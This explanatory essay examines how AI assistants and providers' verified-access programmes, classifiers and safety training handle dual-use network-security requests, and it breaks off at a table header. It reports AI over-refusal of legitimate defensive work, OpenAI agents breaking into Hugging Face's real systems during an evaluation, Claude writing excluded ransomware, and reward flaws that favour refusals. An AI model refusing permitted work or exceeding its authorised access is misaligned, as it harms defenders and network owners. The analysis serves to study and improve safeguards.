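If no answer in the conversation would change the decision, the assistant should decline without asking. This is more considerate to a genuine tester, who might otherwise spend twenty minutes finding and anonymizing a contract only to get the same refusal. The assistant can say that it can't confirm permission, and that declining doesn't mean it thinks the user is lying.

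Questions are more useful when a request is ambiguous. "Find a way to the backup server" could come from an engineer whose nightly backups have stopped arriving, or from someone who wants to get past the firewall. Asking what has gone wrong separates a repair from a break-in without requiring anyone to prove who they are. An intruder could claim that the backups had failed, but would then get advice on checking the backup software and asking the firewall's administrator to restore a connection. That advice is of little use for an attack, so the assistant doesn't need to know whether the claim was true.

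### Advice and action

Linder and colleagues don't distinguish in their ratings between explaining how to do something and doing it. They mention that the distinction could be added, since an organisation might allow an assistant to give guidance or write code but forbid it to carry out the same work. The difference is large enough to change the reply to a request based on a network map.

Suppose the agent handling the segmentation plan can also change the firewalls. Even if the user is honest, the map may be out of date, and the agent may cut off a system that nobody recorded. If there is a 5% chance of a mistake that would do the firm 20 units of harm, the expected loss is 1 unit, half the value of the plan. Proof of permission would not reduce that loss, because it doesn't come from malice. With a written plan, an engineer could notice the missing system before changing the firewalls.

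The agent can keep most of the benefit by working in stages. It could prepare the new firewall rules, show which connections they would close, and save the current settings. A person who runs the network would then approve the change before the agent applies it to one zone. The agent should wait for evidence that the zone still works before starting the next.

Executing the fourth request mostly increases the harm. An agent could carry out steps that the intruder in the AWS case often couldn't, so the contribution rating would rise from meaningful to full or near-full automation. An agent should also be careful about small steps towards the same result. Even trying one of the passwords to see whether it works is a login to somebody's system and needs the owner's permission.

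The October 2025 Model Spec requires models to take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version adds that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. The rule makes sense for security work, because intruders describe attacks as exercises and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during an evaluation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since intended effects can be just as real. The break-in during a penetration test, for example, is an intended effect.

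The revision also bars models from getting round a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly, so an agent that declines to attack a server shouldn't write the same instructions for a second agent. But OpenAI weakened a related rule. Models used to have to control and report side effects, and nobody could override that requirement. It is now a default that a user can explicitly switch off. Mowshowitz cites one opinion that this changes little in practice, because of what users could already do, but regrets the change anyway. The weaker rule is a concern when an agent has access to 60 machines, because the user who switches the default off may not be the person who has to restore the payroll server.

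### The map and its passwords

Whichever of the four requests arrives, the assistant should tell the user that the two passwords are in the file and say where, without repeating them, because each repetition makes another copy. It should advise the firm to change both, because they have left the firm's control and copies may remain in the chat history, in the provider's records and wherever the file was before. Deleting the conversation is worthwhile but may not remove every copy at once.

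Changing a password can break anything that logs in with it. A nightly backup that uses the old password, for example, will stop working until someone updates it. The firm should therefore find out what uses each password, change it on the account and in everything that uses it, check that the old one no longer works, and look through recent logins for any that nobody can explain. This advice is safe to give to anyone because it protects the firm if the user is honest and gives an intruder nothing useful.

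Ideally, the user would remove passwords, names and addresses from the map before sending it. A segmentation plan depends on what the machines do and how they connect, so "backup server 1" works as well as the real name. The user has to use the same replacement for a name throughout, or the links in the map will stop making sense, and should keep the list of real names where the assistant can't see it. The map may still identify the firm if it shows an unusual combination of equipment or the firm's public internet address.

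Redaction doesn't suit every task. Someone tracing a fault may need the exact addresses, because the fault may be a wrong digit in one of them. The user can then send only the part of the map that covers the fault, and an assistant can encourage this by asking for just the entries for the two or three relevant machines.

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could also reveal details of the map in a later answer to someone else who uses the same account. By Mowshowitz's account, the 2026 Model Spec's section on memories and context from tools tells models not to give away private information when they use either. The simplest precaution is not to store the map. The assistant has no need to remember the password to the backup server, though it might reasonably remember that a user prefers short plans.

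### Whether refusals mainly hurt defenders

Many security professionals would object that refusing the fourth request achieves little. An intruder can turn to another model, a stolen account or ordinary attack software, while a hired tester who follows the rules loses a useful tool. Irregular made a version of this argument in *Navigating Dual-Use*, warning that excessive restrictions drive away customers and hurt legitimate research. Hugging Face's responders had to change models in the middle of an emergency, which shows that restrictions do hurt legitimate users.

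The objection is correct about how to measure harm. H should include only the damage that a refusal would prevent, so if an intruder could find an equally good route elsewhere in five minutes, H is close to zero. This is often roughly true of basic techniques. Irregular suggests that anything an undergraduate would learn adds little risk, because many people need it and it is easy to find. Refusing to explain what a firewall does, or how segmentation works, would prevent almost no harm.

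A route through a particular network, however, isn't in any textbook, so somebody has to work it out from the map. The intruder in the AWS case asked an AI service to do that after existing tools had failed. Because that intruder had so little skill, a refusal could have ended the attempt on that victim, though it would at most delay a skilled intruder.

With the invented figures of a 20% chance of malice and a benefit of 1 unit, helping becomes the better choice only if H falls from 50 units to below 4. For that to happen, more than 92% of the harm would have to occur through other means even after a refusal. This could become true as models that anyone can download improve, and a developer should then change the policy. But it is hard to defend as a general assumption while intruders with access to several AI services still bring this work to the ones that might refuse.

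People who raise this objection usually count the attacker's alternatives but overlook that honest testers have alternatives too. Hugging Face found another model, and most testers could plan a route themselves given more time. If that reduces the benefit of an answer from 1 unit to half a unit, the break-even point for H falls from 4 units to 2.

This argument is strongest against refusals of the first three requests. A firm that can't get help with segmentation may leave its network undivided for another year, which would make the next intruder's work easier, and refusing the plan would have prevented almost no harm. A developer who wants to reduce the harm that refusals do to defenders should start with these. The refusals of safe requests in *CyberDualEval* would be wrong under almost any plausible values of B and H.

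## Checking users and screening requests outside the conversation

A hired tester can't prove in a chat that a contract exists, but can show an AI provider a passport, company registration or accreditation beforehand. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all introduced some form of verified access, which places fewer restrictions on accounts whose holders the provider has checked. Two people who send the same message may now get different answers depending on their accounts.

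Providers combine these checks with classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. The screening is strict for ordinary accounts and looser for approved ones. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", so for many security tasks, whether a user gets help depends more on the account's approval than on what the user writes.

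A verified account could be much stronger evidence than a claim of permission. In the invented example of the user who wants a route to machines they can't reach, the assistant needed evidence 12.5 times as common among honest senders as among malicious ones. A verified account would meet that threshold if half of the honest testers had one and no more than 4% of the intruders could use one. But the chance that a sender without a verified account was malicious would then rise from 20% to about 32%, so the remaining honest testers would look more suspicious. Some of them may be freelancers who don't qualify for the programme or have never heard of it.

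### What classifiers add and where they err

A classifier lets a provider block a dangerous answer even after a user has persuaded the main model to help, and the provider can set it differently for different accounts. Anthropic designed the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to sort security work into four categories. The table gives the examples most relevant to a network map.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
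|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Tampering with logs, taking stolen data out of a network, ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, moving between machines, bypassing a login | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
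| Benign use | Network administration, firewall configuration, log analysis, incident response | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The segmentation plan is benign under this scheme, and the route to further machines is high-risk dual use. The ranking of exposures probably belongs in the low-risk category, where an honest user can't count on getting an answer. A plan for managing a penetration test is harder to classify, because it mentions penetration testing throughout but would give an intruder almost no help.

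Classifiers also react to material that the user didn't write. In September 2026, a classifier interrupted a blogger's coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 and passed the work to an older, weaker model. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) explains that these classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A network map with security alerts attached might therefore trigger one, even if the user only wants help with a cable fault.

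Incident responders are especially likely to have this problem because their evidence is mostly an attacker's commands. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 log records to analyse when it investigated the July break-in, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). The company complained that commercial safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

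A classifier can't tell who owns a system either. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple flaws in their own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work, even though Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows people to test their own systems. This is one person's account, and the engineer didn't say which Claude model was involved, but the post received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News, so other readers evidently related to it.

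KIberblick advises users in this position to explain that the project is theirs and that they want to defend it. This may well help, but a classifier that became less strict in response to such an unverified claim would recreate the problem that verified access is supposed to solve.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic introduced its programme in April 2026 with one level of access and replaced that single level with three tiers on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules.

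| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, building attack tools | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
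| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals must have a paid account and an original government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

To qualify for Red Team Access, a penetration testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name. This can be an accreditation such as CREST or CHECK, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, recent public credit for finding a software flaw, or authority to assign official numbers to such flaws. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services and employ at least two certified testers. It must also provide a recent client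 reference, or a redacted statement of work or test report.

An in-house team must prove that its organisation has a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, state its approximate size and provide evidence of its own skill, such as certifications, published work or a redacted report from an earlier test.

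In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. The NIST guide recommends something close to this for professional testers. But the team confirms this when it applies, before planning most of the tests, so Anthropic gets a promise about how the team works but no evidence about any particular network. Anthropic doesn't list this confirmation among the documents for outside testing firms.

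#### Work for clients

By default, Anthropic limits approved organisations to security work on their own code, products and infrastructure. They may also look for flaws in other companies' systems under the rules of a bug bounty, as long as they do so independently rather than for a client. A firm that tests clients' networks therefore needs a second approval, usually as a "managed service". The firm's own staff must operate Claude and review the finished work before the client receives it. The client can't give Claude instructions or see its unedited answers.

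Anthropic approves each service a firm offers and doesn't require a new approval for each client or test. Requiring one would be slow, but it would come closer to the permission that matters for a network map.

#### What remains prohibited

All three tiers prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. A tester whose client wants an overload test cannot use Claude for that part.

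Anthropic also requires data retention so it can look for misuse in members' conversations. Organisations that are already exempt for its most advanced models can stay exempt for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a few organisations received more permissive models.

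In April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it would be neither practical nor appropriate for the company to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it should rely on objective criteria such as identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's approach. Anthropic was then giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model too dangerous for wide release. The two companies' programmes have since become more alike.

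#### The same request at different levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives examples of how its models answered the same request at different levels of access. The first request was for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, with instructions. On an ordinary account, either a filter blocked the request or GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help, such as a way to find affected software. On a verified account, GPT-5.5 built the demonstration and a vulnerable practice server, wrote the instructions and offered to add a repaired version.

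The request contained no explanation or claim of permission, so the replies differed because of the account. But OpenAI chose the examples to illustrate its programme, and one reply at each level can't show how often the models behave this way.

The second request asked the model to run the demonstration against a named live server. GPT-5.5 on a verified account declined and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for users who had passed stronger checks, wrote a program to attack the named server and tested it on a local practice system. The published request doesn't show who owned the live server. A vetted tester might well have had permission to attack it, but the model relied on the account's vetted status as evidence of that permission.

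#### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August, OpenAI reorganised verified access into two tiers of its Daybreak security products. Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red is for penetration testing and other authorised attacks, and includes specialised models.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how many advanced security requests each model completed:

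| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused them. This result is compatible with *CyberDualEval*, which traced nearly all closed models' refusals to filters, because a filter that blocks a request first hides what the model would have done. OpenAI's result suggests that the model would often have refused anyway. A provider that wants to help verified testers with such work therefore has to change the model as well as the filter.

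The 95.0% figure measures willingness to help. It doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber can tell a permitted test from an unauthorized one, so OpenAI relies heavily on its checks on who gets access to the model.

By late November, OpenAI had made Blue less useful for people who want the newest models. Under its access rules, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards on Blue accounts and refuse fewer requests only with Red. Organisations need a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Approved users still have to switch on the reduced restrictions, so a security team's ordinary work stays under the standard safeguards.

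Members may work on systems they don't own if they have explicit permission to test them. They may not give customers access to the models or build Daybreak into products for outsiders.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched a more selective programme on 2 September. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reports that the programme has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others rely on. Partners can use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws in code.

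Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may use the model for authorized attack simulations, malware analysis and similar defensive or academic research. They can give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams, and must track how employees use the model.

Applications go through Google Cloud account teams, and Google describes no route for individual testers. Other Google Cloud customers can still use CodeMender with publicly available models. This would help them repair their code, but it doesn't replace verified access for planning a penetration test.

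### Identity and permission for a particular network

Suppose an employee of an accredited testing firm sends the map of 60 machines and asks for a route to the backup servers. The provider has verified that the firm does this type of work, but it doesn't know whether the map belongs to a client, whether the client excluded the backup servers from the test, or whether the contract has already ended.

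Checking a passport doesn't show which systems a user is targeting or whether the work is authorized, and the providers leave both questions to their members. OpenAI states that Daybreak does not authorize activity outside systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. It also wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about both questions.

Once an account check has removed most intruders, honest testers who misread their scope can cause more harm than the intruders who remain. Suppose, with invented figures, that verified accounts send 1,000 requests for a route. Five come from intruders using stolen accounts, and answering each one does 50 units of harm. Another 50 come from honest testers who misread their scope, and answering each one does 10 units of harm. The other 945 answers each give the tester 1 unit of benefit. The total harm is 750 units, two-thirds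 of it from mistakes, and the net benefit is 195. If 100 testers had misread their scope, the answers would do more harm than good.

A pasted scope document is more useful on a verified account than on an anonymous one. An honest tester has good reason to provide the real document and to welcome a warning that the next machine is on the excluded list. The assistant should therefore keep checking scope even after the provider has verified the user.

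A stricter programme could ask the client to use its own account to confirm the addresses and dates of each test. This still would not establish who owns every machine on the network, and the AI provider would learn about a test that the client might want to keep secret.

When the assistant works as an agent, the organisation can enforce part of the scope itself. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". A firewall can block an agent from every address outside the agreed test, even if the agent misunderstands its instructions, but it can't stop someone from using a written plan elsewhere.

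### Stolen accounts and other companies' platforms

Attackers already use stolen API keys, and verified accounts are more attractive to thieves because they come with fewer restrictions.

Both main programmes therefore require stronger account security. Anthropic currently makes Defense Access members replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will ban long-lived keys for these members and require them to use a login method that resists fake sign-in pages. Red Team members must already use such a login, work on company-controlled devices and pass background checks. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in.

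These measures make theft harder, but an intruder who has taken over a tester's computer may be able to use a session that is already open. They also do little to stop a tester who passes every check from attacking a network without permission. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that the programme's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

An OpenAI contract addendum also requires most customers to cover the costs of other people's claims against OpenAI if someone uses the customer's approved credentials in breach of its terms. This gives a testing firm a good reason to watch its accounts, but it doesn't warn the owner of the network under attack.

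Checking users is harder when they reach a model through another company's product, because the AI provider may see only the product's account, not the person using it. OpenAI gave this as a reason to limit its more permissive models on third-party platforms. Anthropic lets users of some platforms link their own verified accounts, but only for its two lower tiers. It also restricts the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety warnings.

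### Delays, exclusions and mistakes

An incident responder may not be able to wait two days for approval. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran programmes for vetted defenders in July 2026, when a security chief quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* complained that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way round the safeguards. The complaint was too sweeping, but such a programme is little help in an emergency to a team that hasn't already joined, so organisations that might need one should apply in advance.

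Freelancers have a longer-lasting problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI both offer individuals only their lowest tier and put penetration testing in a higher one. A one-person testing company can't meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers, though public credit for finding a flaw might qualify it instead.

Other applicants may fail because of where they work or whom they serve. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they have little to do with whether the network owner has permitted a particular test.

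Anthropic expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and warns that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked. OpenAI gives a similar warning, and its troubleshooting guide lists ambiguity as one reason for a continued block, so a verified tester may still have to explain a request. Support staff can't overturn a failed identity check. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access after a technical error in its verification process, and asked them to apply again.

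The opposite mistake, letting a prohibited request through, is more dangerous. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes joining Anthropic's programme in April after being blocked from security research. Approval took a few days and explicitly excluded ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 still wrote some. Helton concluded that the verification wasn't very robust and that the remaining limits looked more like suggestions. This was one test of the original programme, so it doesn't show how the October version performs, but it does show why providers need to keep screening requests from approved accounts.

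Helton compares verified access to the rules that require banks to identify their customers, learn what normal activity looks like and examine risky accounts more closely. The comparison is useful for monitoring, since a testing firm that suddenly works at three in the morning on networks in twelve countries deserves attention. But a bank can usually see where money is going, while an AI provider often can't tell who owns the machine at an internal address.

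#### The cost of keeping records

Monitoring also creates a risk. KIberblick objects that members of Anthropic's programme must let the company keep and monitor traffic that may describe weaknesses in the members' own products. Hired testers must also consider their clients' confidentiality.

Anthropic's reason for keeping these records is also sound. A provider that deletes every conversation can't later notice that a verified account has attacked ten unrelated organisations. Storing the records in systems the customer controls could reduce the number of copies, but the provider would still need enough access to investigate.

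### Models without these controls

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which also meant it didn't have to share its data. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious files during an attack, and that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but his practical complaint is hard to dismiss.

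David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, went further and argued there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. The case supports this for analysing an attacker's logs. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would have been equally good at planning a route through an unfamiliar network, the kind of help that stricter access is meant to deny intruders.

Providers can also limit what a user receives from a powerful model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The company therefore lets business customers use the model to scan their code and suggest repairs, but gives them no way to ask it for an attack.

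A similar tool for networks could read a map and return only a segmentation plan. A small charity could use it without proving anything about its staff, and an intruder would get little from it. A hired tester who needs the route would still have to be verified.

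## Training a model to make the distinction

Account checks and filters control who can use a less restricted model, but the model itself still has to choose a reply. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol learned in training to refuse some work, such as penetration tests of live systems, even when no filters are in place. A developer can try to train a model to help with a segmentation plan and refuse to give a route through the network, but the training can accidentally teach it something else.

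### From a written policy to a trained model

Training starts with a written policy. OpenAI's older policy on illegal activity classified requests, and a model had to refuse any that sought advice on wrongdoing or looked too much like it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer policy that judges the answer by whether it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting and help with a particular target count against an answer, while a general overview is usually acceptable. The policy would presumably rule out giving a route through one firm's network but allow an explanation of how segmentation limits a break-in.

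The developer then needs example conversations that follow the policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to produce them without people writing the answers. OpenAI started with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety examples. The model answered requests that came with the relevant part of the policy attached, and OpenAI recorded its written reasoning along with its answers. A grading model with access to the policy filtered out the poor ones. OpenAI then deleted the policy text from the prompts and trained the model to imitate the remaining reasoning and answers, so the model had to learn to recall the policy and reason about it.

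The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In deliberative alignment the grader is again a model that can read the policy, but people can grade answers too. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of AI companies, suggests that security experts could compare two answers to an ambiguous question, one that details an attack technique and one that explains how to defend against it.

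OpenAI argued for teaching the policy directly because a model trained only on labelled examples has to work out the rule behind them and may get it wrong. Its o1 model did better than GPT-4o both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the policy.

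### Safe-completion training

Deliberative alignment still taught a model to choose between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness with two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, which had this training, answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Two people who want the same thing from a network map could likewise get different answers because one request sounds more suspicious.

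OpenAI introduced a replacement, safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its example conversations teach the model to answer harmless requests in full, to give general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts a subject, and otherwise to refuse with a brief reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one score measures how well the answer keeps to the policy (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

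r = h × s

An answer with a serious violation scores 0 for safety and therefore 0 overall, however helpful it is. One with a minor violation gets a safety score between 0 and the maximum. An answer can score for helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives and explaining a refusal well.

The next table applies the formula to the user who wants a route to machines they can't reach. The scores are invented.

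| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full route | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirms that a route exists but doesn't describe it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| States that it is leaving out the route, and offers help with restricting access | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The formula doesn't include the chance that the user is malicious. The people who write the policy have to weigh that chance when they decide what counts as a violation, so the model can concentrate on its answer. Intent matters to the model only when a user openly states a plan to do harm. OpenAI's policy then requires the model to refuse even general information that it would otherwise give, so an intruder who announced a plan to extort the firm would not get the segmentation plan either.

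Multiplying the scores can also reward a slightly unsafe answer more than a safe one. If a fully helpful answer reveals slightly too much and gets 0.8 for safety, its reward is 0.8, which is higher than the 0.6 for the best safe reply in the table. The method therefore depends on how severely the safety grader marks small violations.

#### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also a little more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they were more helpful by more than one point on a four-point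 scale, because the model offered safe alternatives where the other version refused.

GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, though GPT-5 was a stronger model in general. GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On a separate set of biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

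Human reviewers broadly agreed when they compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled experiment, they found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the others.

In one result from the controlled experiment, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, a category that includes cybercrime. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, which is what the reward would encourage if its grader was lenient about small violations. They don't report security requests separately, so the gain on a request involving, say, a network map could be larger or smaller than the average.

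### Training pairs for a network map

The fireworks questions suggest building training examples by changing one thing at a time and deciding beforehand whether the answer should change with it. The pairs below are inferred from the published methods and don't describe any company's training data. The account in each example is an ordinary one unless otherwise noted in the table.

| What stays the same | What differs | Should the help change? |
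|---|---|---|
| The map | One user wants a segmentation plan, the other a route to further machines | Yes. Give the plan, decline the route |
| The map and a request to rank repairs | One user writes in attack vocabulary, the other in plain language | No |
| A request for a segmentation plan | One user claims permission, the other doesn't | No |
| A request for a route | One user claims permission, the other doesn't | No. Decline both |
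| A request for a route | One user pastes in a scope document | No. Decline both, but offer to check the document for gaps |
| A request for a test-management plan | One scope excludes the backup servers, the other includes them | Yes. The plan should follow the scope |
| A request for a route within a stated scope | The provider's system marks one account as approved for penetration testing | Yes. Help the approved user |
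| A request for a segmentation plan | One map contains passwords | Only by adding a warning to change them |
| A request to close unused connections | One model can only write, the other can change the firewalls | Yes. The agent should get approval before each change |

Where the help should stay the same, the wording can still vary. A reply might acknowledge that the user is a tester, as long as it contains the same technical content. A developer could also grade both halves of a pair together and reward the model only if both are right, as *SudoBench* does when it tests office agents. A model that refused everything would then fail every pair that includes a request it should help with.

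Unlike a typed claim, an account's approved status comes from the provider, and OpenAI already trains a model to respond to a similar signal. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to follow a second, stricter boundary that rules out most dual-use security help. OpenAI can turn it on for accounts it considers high-risk, whatever their users write. A developer could presumably train a looser boundary for approved testers in the same way, although OpenAI has so far relied on separate models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber for its most permissive access.

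Paired examples can also teach a model shortcuts. If every request for a route mentioned a backup server and no request for a segmentation plan did, the model could learn to refuse questions about backups. The developer therefore needs examples that cover many kinds of networks and many phrasings, including harmless requests that sound aggressive and harmful ones that sound routine.

### How the training signal can go wrong

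#### Vocabulary instead of consequences

If nearly every training example about moving between machines ends in a refusal, a model could score almost perfectly by refusing whenever the subject comes up. But an engineer who wants to segment a network will mention it too, since segmentation is meant to prevent that movement. The 2024 models in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which often refused to help with system hardening, may have learned something like this. Teaching the policy directly should help because it gives the model a reason to consider besides the wording of the request, though the model may not use it.

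#### Distrust of anyone who mentions permission

Yuan and colleagues observe that people who disguise malicious requests often present them as security research or coursework. Developers train models to resist such disguises, and OpenAI uses automated attackers to write many of the examples. Training on these examples could distort what a model learns about claims of permission. If a training set had 500 requests from attackers, 400 of which claimed permission, and 500 from honest users, 50 of which did, 89% of the claims would come from attackers. In the earlier invented example of real traffic, only 1.5% of the users who claimed permission were malicious. Developers can correct this by adding many honest requests that claim permission, along with the same requests without the claim.

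#### Trust in any scope document

Training a model to refuse fewer legitimate requests could also make it comply with requests it should refuse. If the new examples show users pasting in a scope document and then getting what they asked for, the model may learn that any such document is enough. Examples in which the document has expired, excludes the target machines or lists another company's addresses would teach the model to check what the document covers, but they can't teach it to recognise a good forgery.

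#### Graders who like a confident refusal

Anyone can see that a polite refusal is safe and well written, but it takes an expert to check a segmentation plan for 60 machines. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models can exploit flaws in the reward, for instance by writing at needless length or appealing to a grader's biases.

Safe-completion training reduces this problem by giving bare refusals a low score, but because it also rewards indirect help, it may score elaborate refusals too highly. Suppose the safety grader wrongly gives 0 to 30% of good segmentation plans and 1 to the rest. A fully helpful plan then scores 0.7 on average. If the helpfulness grader gives 0.75 to a courteous refusal with a list of alternatives, the model gets more reward by refusing, whereas at 0.4 it would get more by writing the plan. The two graders' errors can together train the model to refuse even if neither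 grader is very wrong, so security specialists should check both.

Better refusals don't solve this. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but makes the refusals more explanatory and constructive. That would improve the reply to someone who wants a route, but an engineer whose harmless request is refused would still not get the plan.

### Correction after release

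Developers learn from real use where training has failed. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when tests or monitoring find harmful answers, the company's safeguards staff can work with the people who train Claude to update the reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They can also change the standing instructions of a model already in use, which is presumably quicker. Investigators look for misuse that the automated systems miss, partly by comparing activity on Anthropic's services with outside reports and by watching forums where attackers talk.

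This describes how a misuse case could influence a later model, but Anthropic doesn't name a break-in that changed Claude's training. It is therefore unknown whether the false bug bounty story in the Mexican case became a training example. Anthropic's clearest example of outside knowledge shaping the training is about self-harm. A crisis-support organisation helped the company teach Claude to give more nuanced replies on that subject.

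OpenAI describes its security training more specifically. Since GPT-5.5, it has added practice tasks for agents, which start from records of real security-related use, and it trains models to act safely in these tasks as well as give safe answers. An agent trained only to give safe answers could try passwords on a system and then write a careful final message.

Misuse cases show developers where a model helped an attacker, but not where it wrongly refused a defender. A break-in leaves victims and evidence, while an engineer who gets a false refusal usually just closes the window, so developers have to look for false refusals or wait for complaints. By August 2026, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates on all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less after security researchers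 reported persistent refusals from its predecessor. The new model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. This is a drawback for penetration testers, whose clients pay for the report.

### Whether newer models make fewer errors of both kinds

A developer can reduce harmful compliance by making a model refuse more, so a safety score means little without a measure of how often the model helps with legitimate requests. The table shows three comparisons that include both. The Claude figures come from *Claude Code*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The others come from OpenAI's Astra system card and concern biology, where OpenAI publishes both rates.

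| Test | Change of model | Harmful or risky requests handled safely | Legitimate requests helped |
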